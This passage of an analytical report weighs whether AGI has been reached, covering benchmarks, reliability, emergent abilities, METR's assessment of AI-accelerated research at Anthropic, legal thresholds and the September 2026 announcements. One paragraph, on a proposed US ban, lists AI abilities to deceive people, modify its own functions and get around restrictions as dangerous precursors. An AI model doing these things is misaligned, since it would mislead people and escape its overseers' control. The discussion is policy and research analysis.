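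The measure also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that require judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. When models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can check the answers, but they can't automatically check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

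The time horizon works only where longer tasks are generally harder for AI. They aren't on the Remote Labor Index, so there may be no meaningful horizon for freelance work as a whole. A horizon of a week in software is strong evidence about performance in software but little evidence of generality.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark tasks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. For 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because these estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, the gap doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. It is still a good reason not to treat the horizon as the length of assignment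 an employer could safely hand over.

Even on tasks like METR's, a 50% success rate is often too low. A model with an independent 50% chance at each of five tasks will complete all five only about 3% of the time. Someone also has to check the work, and the time horizon doesn't include the hours spent checking, which are what we would measure under the helpfulness argument.

### Is there only one scale?

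One system is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If each is better than the other at something, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, rate four systems on generality and three other dimensions: autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), and goal complexity (how complicated its aims can be).

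| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude equals or beats both ChatGPT and AlphaGo on every dimension, and the car does the same against AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no clear order. For example, the car is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality. Adding up the levels would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but counting generality three times would put Claude ahead by 19 to 18. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the levels, and they call the results profiles.

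The same problem arises among language models, even though they are much more alike. Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, but Epoch's work trial rated them equal. Astra's results also vary by task. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, lists scores of 97.6% on very hard mathematics, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on office workflows. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder than another, but a buyer who needs office work done would learn little from the mathematics score.

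A single scale could still be a good summary if models that do well on one test nearly always do well on others. The single factor that accounted for 90% of the variation on Krakauer's five core benchmarks is evidence of this, but it partly reflected later models being better at everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer predicted each model's benchmark scores from its release date, then measured how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. Models that beat the prediction on one benchmark still tended to do so on the rest, and the common factor accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, even after allowing for their age.

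The common factor may be getting weaker as companies specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer had too few models to confirm statistically that a second factor had appeared.

Krakauer also examined what remained of the scores after subtracting the common factor. Models that did better at competition mathematics than their overall level would suggest also tended to do so on advanced science questions. School arithmetic and programming formed another such pair. Scores in one pair tended to fall as scores in the other rose, which he interprets as a trade-off between abilities.

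Much of this apparent trade-off comes from the arithmetic. When five tests contribute about equally to the common factor, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on some tests has to be below it on others. Even without any real trade-off, the average correlation between the leftovers would be around −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two pairs are more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't determine which tests go together.

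All five benchmarks consist of written questions or short programming problems with checkable answers. Their common factor supports a single scale for that kind of test, but it can't predict how models would rank at remembering a client for months or learning an unfamiliar game. Krakauer would rather ask how many dimensions it takes to describe a system's abilities than how much general intelligence it has.

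Uneven progress also affects when systems will meet the various definitions of AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept and expects there could be big gaps between the dates when systems meet different definitions. A system with uneven abilities could do most office work years before it could learn a new job from experience, or the other way round. If every ability improved together, a system that met one definition would soon meet the others, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

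## Could a smooth scale still contain a threshold?

Something can change smoothly while its effects change suddenly. Water warms gradually, for example, but at sea level it boils at 100 °C. People who think of AGI as a threshold can therefore accept that ability grows gradually. Some of them expect a sudden change in what AI can be used for or how fast it improves. Others claim only that a threshold can be real even if it isn't sharp.

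### Heaps and the Bay Area

The modest claim draws on an ancient puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. But anyone who applies that rule 9,999 times must conclude that a single grain is a heap.

The same reasoning would show that AGI is impossible, but it must be flawed, because it would also show that no child ever becomes an adult. Suppose a program that only plays chess gains one small skill at a time. No single addition seems to turn a narrow system into an AGI, so, on this argument, even a machine that could do everything people do would not be one.

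Philosophers disagree about where the heap paradox goes wrong. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, although nobody can know it. Kit Fine counts a sentence about heaps as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the border. Others think "this is a heap" can be partly true. Some cases are clear on all three views, so an unclear border doesn't make a concept empty. Deep Blue was not an AGI, and a machine that could learn and do everything people can would be one by almost anyone's definition.

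In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver leaving New York can name that destination without deciding whether Santa Cruz is part of it. Disputes over the border grow as the car gets closer, but the Bay Area is no less real. By analogy, arguments over whether a system counts as AGI may be a sign that AGI is close, and they don't show that the term is meaningless.

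The Bay Area comparison is a good defence of the word "AGI", but it doesn't establish a threshold. Nothing special happens to a car at the edge of the Bay Area, so the comparison also fits the view that "AGI" names a range on a scale. People also disagree about more than where AGI begins. Passengers who argue about whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area can still agree on the map, but people who define AGI by paid work are measuring something different from people who define it by learning.

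Toner uses a similar image but draws a different conclusion. Her "fuzzy cloud" was useful to point at from far away, but she thinks the best systems are now inside it, so different listeners imagine different things when they hear "AGI". She recommends naming the specific milestone that someone expects to change the world, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Her advice is compatible with Irving's point, since "the Bay Area" is a good name for a region even though it is too imprecise to guide someone through the last few miles.

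### Small errors over many steps

A more ambitious argument for a threshold starts from reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

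| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | On 100 steps | On 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One reply is that the improvement only looks small. Going from 99% to 99.9% means making a tenth as many mistakes, which may take a lot of work. The table also shows no single jump, because each tenfold cut in errors lets the system handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Short tasks become feasible first and long ones later, so an economy with tasks of every length could see steady progress. This is also why a measure like METR's time horizon can rise smoothly while success on one task rises sharply.

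The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them, but real systems can check their work. If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, it performs as if it were 99.9% reliable on each step. Learning to catch its mistakes could therefore make a system much more useful, even if it got no better at the individual steps. Checking helps less if the system has misunderstood the assignment, because it may then miss the same mistake every time.

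### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it was "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If abilities appeared this way, developers could not use tests of small models to predict what a large one would do.

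Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A common rule gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a four-digit answer right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all four right rises from 6% to 24% to 66%, which looks much more sudden. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that such rules could disguise gradual progress.

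Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points. Models learned a given skill in only some runs, and larger models learned it in a larger share of runs. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a jump where the chance of learning the skill had risen gradually.

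A real jump can also be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models further on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could use this shift to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

A model's usefulness can change suddenly even when a smooth scoring method shows gradual improvement. A bank can't use a total with only three of its four digits right, so it may care only about the all-or-nothing score. But these studies mostly concern individual skills, such as arithmetic, and a sudden gain in one skill doesn't amount to a sudden gain in generality.

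### The last missing ability

For some jobs, automating one part without the rest is useless. A lorry might drive itself on motorways but need a person to manoeuvre it around the depot. If the driver has to ride along for the whole trip, the company still pays a full day's wages. Once the lorry can handle the depot too, the company no longer has to pay a driver for that trip, even though the final improvement may have been no larger than earlier ones.

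The effect also appears where automation does save time. If machines do half of a job instantly, one person can produce twice as much. If they do 90%, one person can produce ten times as much, and at 99%, 100 times. The slowest human part still sets the limit until machines do 100% of the job, when output depends only on the number of machines. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this reasoning to programming at AI companies. If work other than coding takes half the time and can't be skipped, even infinitely fast coding can at most double output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

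The last thing an AI system needs before it can take over a job may be better surrounding software rather than more intelligence. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd discusses a definition on which employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Some people say that models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right surrounding software. Todd replies that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' own skills, and that software nobody has built is still missing.

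The main weakness of this argument is that employers can reorganise work. The haulage company could station drivers at depots beside the motorway, where ten of them might look after 100 lorries. Most of the driving jobs would then disappear before any lorry could do the whole trip alone. The tasks that machines can't yet do also differ between occupations. A self-driving lorry might need to park better, while an AI legal assistant needs to judge better which documents matter, so automation could arrive in many small jumps spread over years.

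A large jump is more likely if the same missing ability keeps AI from doing many jobs. Long-term memory is the best candidate in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and nearly every job requires people to remember what happened last week. A breakthrough in memory could give AI the last ability it needs for many jobs at once. Even then, slow adoption could delay the effect on wages and employment.

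### AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback argument is that if AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster. Whether this leads to runaway acceleration depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to develop, and every generation doubles the speed of research. If each advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next generations will take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. The waits shrink so fast that an endless series of generations would fit into four years. If each advance takes twice as much work, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, and every generation takes 12 months. If each advance takes three times as much work, the waits grow to 18 months and then 27.

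In this simple model, a multiplier of exactly two separates acceleration from slowdown. Smooth changes thus produce a real threshold, and this is the strongest of the four arguments. Physical limits such as the supply of chips would eventually stop any runaway acceleration, but AI could improve a great deal first. Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI had arrived, because an AI system might be excellent at AI research and still unable to do a nurse's job.

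The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

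In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The "if" is important, because a single doubling of the pace fits both a runaway and a one-time gain. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where models tend to do best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

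Revenue growth is weaker evidence of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and triples each year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

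Feedback may also begin long before AI can do research alone. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The evidence supports faster progress and makes a runaway more plausible than it was a year ago, but it doesn't yet show a jump. To show one, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising with each generation of AI, including on work without clear answers.

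### Why lawmakers draw lines anyway

A legislature can set a legal threshold without believing in a natural one. People mature gradually and at different ages, but many countries let everyone vote at 18 because election officials can check a date of birth but not maturity. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that AGI is not an "actionable" threshold. Lawmakers can respond by choosing something easier to measure, much as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced their AGI clause with fixed dates and amounts.

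The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" without requiring anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI. Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. These are all matters of degree, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that pass this test but do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

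The Act has a second, higher threshold for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Regulators presume a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the figure in the guidelines. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model to the group even if it falls below the threshold.

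Computing power is useful to regulate because a company can estimate it before training starts and an official can check it without testing the model. Two companies with the same figure face the same presumption. But a model trained with 1% more than the limit is practically the same as one trained with 1% less. The limit also becomes less accurate as methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, matching the ability of a model at today's limit would take only a ninth as much in two years. Models can also gain ability by reasoning for longer while in use, without any increase in training.

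The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would set its thresholds by ability instead. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks. The word "match" puts this threshold close to many definitions of AGI and much lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition, which would be a narrower ban.

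The bill would also prohibit systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

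Banning precursors makes sense if feedback could produce a jump, because a ban that applied only after superintelligence existed might come too late. But it would also cover systems that are not superintelligent. Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing systems. The word "greatly" also raises the problem of the heap again, since a court would have to decide whether doubling research speed was enough. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but thinks the permanent ban goes too far.

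Precise numbers avoid arguments over words like "greatly", but they can suggest more certainty than the evidence allows. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if research automation is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two.

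METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the main indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 15. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An early-warning line can be useful even if nothing dramatic happens when a model crosses it, if the company treats 1.97 as a reason to prepare rather than as proof that it still has time.

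## Has AGI already been reached?

Since 2023, people have announced several times, on quite different grounds, that AGI has arrived. Unlike Anthropic, they rarely offer a number that others can debate.

### From "sparks" to *Nature*

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The team asked the model to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to draw a unicorn by writing graphics code, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. From the results, the team concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The researchers also found that it planned badly and had no long-term memory, and they called their own method informal. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor,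 and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because OpenAI had not released that version.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dropped the word "incomplete" later that year. The next prominent claim came in February 2026, when the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They started from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think people can recognise clear cases without one. They judge machines by their behaviour because people judge one another that way.

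According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require for AGI because so few people achieve it. They thought the leading models had reached the lower two tiers.

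They argue largely by asking whether people would pass the tests that critics set for machines. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. They answer the objection that models lack bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Critics also object that models need far more data than children do, and their reply is that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. The chess reply doesn't work against a definition based on learning efficiency, like Chollet's.

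In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement that it have a body as biased towards humans. This criticism is fair. An oracle that only answers questions might be very intelligent, but it would fall short of doing almost everything a person's mind does, because that arguably includes controlling movement.

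Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He argued that a machine could pass a typed test without any intelligence of its own by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists every possible typed conversation and a sensible next reply to each. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but it is logically possible, so Maudlin is right that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. Whether this matters depends on the definition of AGI. An employer or a legislator who cares about what a machine can do has little reason to care how it produces its answers, as long as it also handles cases nobody prepared it for.

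*Nature* also published a short response from three critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that benchmark scores are weak evidence of flexibility in the real world. The critics compare language models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do it with new photographs, which nobody took for general intelligence. They also describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models still gave confident answers.

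The experiment is better evidence than the pigeons, which had one skill, whereas a language model has thousands. Some of the reply is also already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. Their complaint that models depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes has held up better, since none of the models in Epoch's November trial met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

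They also accuse others of diluting the term AGI by defining it in terms of paid work, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing people at work.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, criticizes some details of the argument but objects more to the question itself, partly because Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

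### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, said in August that society might have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. He says in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that most people have quietly adapted to AI abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, the answer, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, was that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

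Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to operate a computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that developers used to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and some programs had no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard can in principle work with any of them. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out a circuit board and filled in a draft tax return. Brockman also cited Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

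This is good evidence of breadth, since so much office work happens on a screen. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a demonstration shows that a model can do something, not how often it goes wrong. Brockman's claim was also hard to test. He told Stratechery that with the previous model, Astra or the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold", a prediction about people's opinions that no examination of Astra could refute. 吴 likewise distinguishes claiming that Astra is an AGI, which raises the question of what test it passed, from announcing an era, which can be interpreted in many ways.

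Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was more blunt, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" and mentioning that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. His measure of AGI has changed over time, and in September he gave none. In 2024 he talked about passing almost every exam designed for people, which he thought AI might do within five years. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and he replied that AGI had been achieved. Fortune (2026) reports that he qualified this by saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

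OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been less enthusiastic about the word. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to any of OpenAI's five levels (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). Later that year he said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central. Shortly before Astra's release, he described the term as very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Altman and Brockman could both be right, since a term can be too vague to be useful and still apply to a system under some of its meanings.

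Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that one OpenAI executive expected AGI by the end of the year, another said the company was 80% of the way there, and Brockman described AGI as a spiritual concept. The article takes this disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. But people who define AGI differently would still disagree even if they knew exactly what a machine could do.

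### How researchers and investors replied

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's academic conference and journal, compared the evidence for Astra with tests proposed over decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's levels and several measures of robots and self-driving cars. It also included the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

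The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of OpenAI, the company that made it. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the announcements, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The discovery of the proof is therefore not evidence that Astra is general.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion started by gleem, reproduces his more favourable first reaction to the model itself, Astra. He called it a genuine advance and felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had long recommended. He wanted to know how robust this ability was and expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

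Marcus would also have liked to see Astra try ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks and grouped the ten by the kind of person who could do them.

| Level of ability | Tasks |
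|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

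If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and the tasks may not be divided among ten completely separate systems.

Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was his impression rather than a ruling, and there is now more evidence on several of the tasks. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is the kind of work the last task describes, but the suggested test for that task is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but a mathematician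 worked on it with Claude, and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

Failing the bet would be weak evidence that AGI has not arrived, because almost nobody alive would pass. A system that managed all six tasks in the table's top two rows would still need two of the four that only the most accomplished people can do. This is consistent with Marcus and Brundage's position, since they claim only that success would be strong evidence of AGI. Fortune's coverage went further. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues tangible, but the list is older than that standard and much harder to meet.

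Other researchers doubted that any existing test could support Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about definitions, nobody can say that AGI hasn't been reached either.

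Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Under a standard based on paid work, however, doing an expert's work faster would count for a lot.

The economist Basil Halperin looked for signs of AGI in financial markets. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by one percentage point, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise by about the same amount. Roytburg reports that Astra's release raised these rates only slightly. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases. This suggests that investors don't expect an economic upheaval soon, but it is only indirect evidence of what the models can do, because investors may expect slow adoption or be wrong.

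The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion but not his reasoning. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. It judged that Astra had reached the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, because the model wrote its own tools during ARC-AGI-3 and learned within a session. It found Astra weak at collaboration. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance, but its first stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is close to what most people mean by narrow AI.

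### What each definition implies now

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems of December 2026. No single model has produced all the evidence.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Models can attempt almost anything a user can put into words | Met by 2023 |
| Turing's imitation game | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time | Met in at least one version |
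| Almost all the mental tasks a person can do (Chen and colleagues) | Expert-level results in many fields, but poor lasting memory | Depends on how many gaps "almost all" allows |
| All the abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories; no published scores for the newest models | Not shown |
| Emerging AGI, DeepMind's Level 1 | Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 here | Met by 2023 |
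| Competent AGI, DeepMind's Level 2 | Near-expert results on GDPval's self-contained tasks, weaker results on open-ended work | Depends on what share of tasks "most" means |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | The best system passed 15.8% of Remote Labor Index projects in July; no model met Epoch's employee standard in November | Not met |
| Building a billion-dollar company (Huang in March 2026) | An analyst told Roytburg in September that this was still hypothetical | Not shown |
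| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Up to 100% on unfamiliar games, often in fewer moves than people | Shown for small games only |
| Learning anything, and retaining it (Voss, read strictly) | Models' weights stay fixed after training; notes preserve some of what they learn | Not met, unless notes are enough |
| Success across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can calculate the score | No verdict possible |

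Several of these verdicts depend on whether saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outside aids as a way of hiding a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads had worked far better than anyone expected. If he is right, the zero score for memory storage will matter less and less. The best test would be a job lasting months, in which a system has to realise that it needs a note and find the right one among thousands.

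The two sides also differ on whether "human" means an individual or everything that people can do. Chen compares models with individuals, who all have large gaps in their abilities. No individual speaks every language, and Henry Molaison could not form lasting memories of new facts. Walsh expects an AGI to match all human mental abilities, so he would reject the claim that Astra is an AGI if it failed even one easy task. Both sides can cite the same model if it has a wider range than any one person but fails at something almost everyone can do.

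Whether AGI has been reached also depends on how reliable a system must be. According to Huxiu, Astra could work independently in September for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, and new businesses run by people often lose money too, but it illustrates why someone who has to pay for mistakes might reject a system that looks general in a demonstration.

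The verdict under OpenAI's charter depends least on interpretation. Physical jobs make up much of the economy, but even without them current systems don't meet the charter's definition, because the best ones failed most of the freelance projects, which people do entirely on computers. Counting only well-specified tasks with a clear result could give a more favourable verdict, but the charter's definition is much broader than that.

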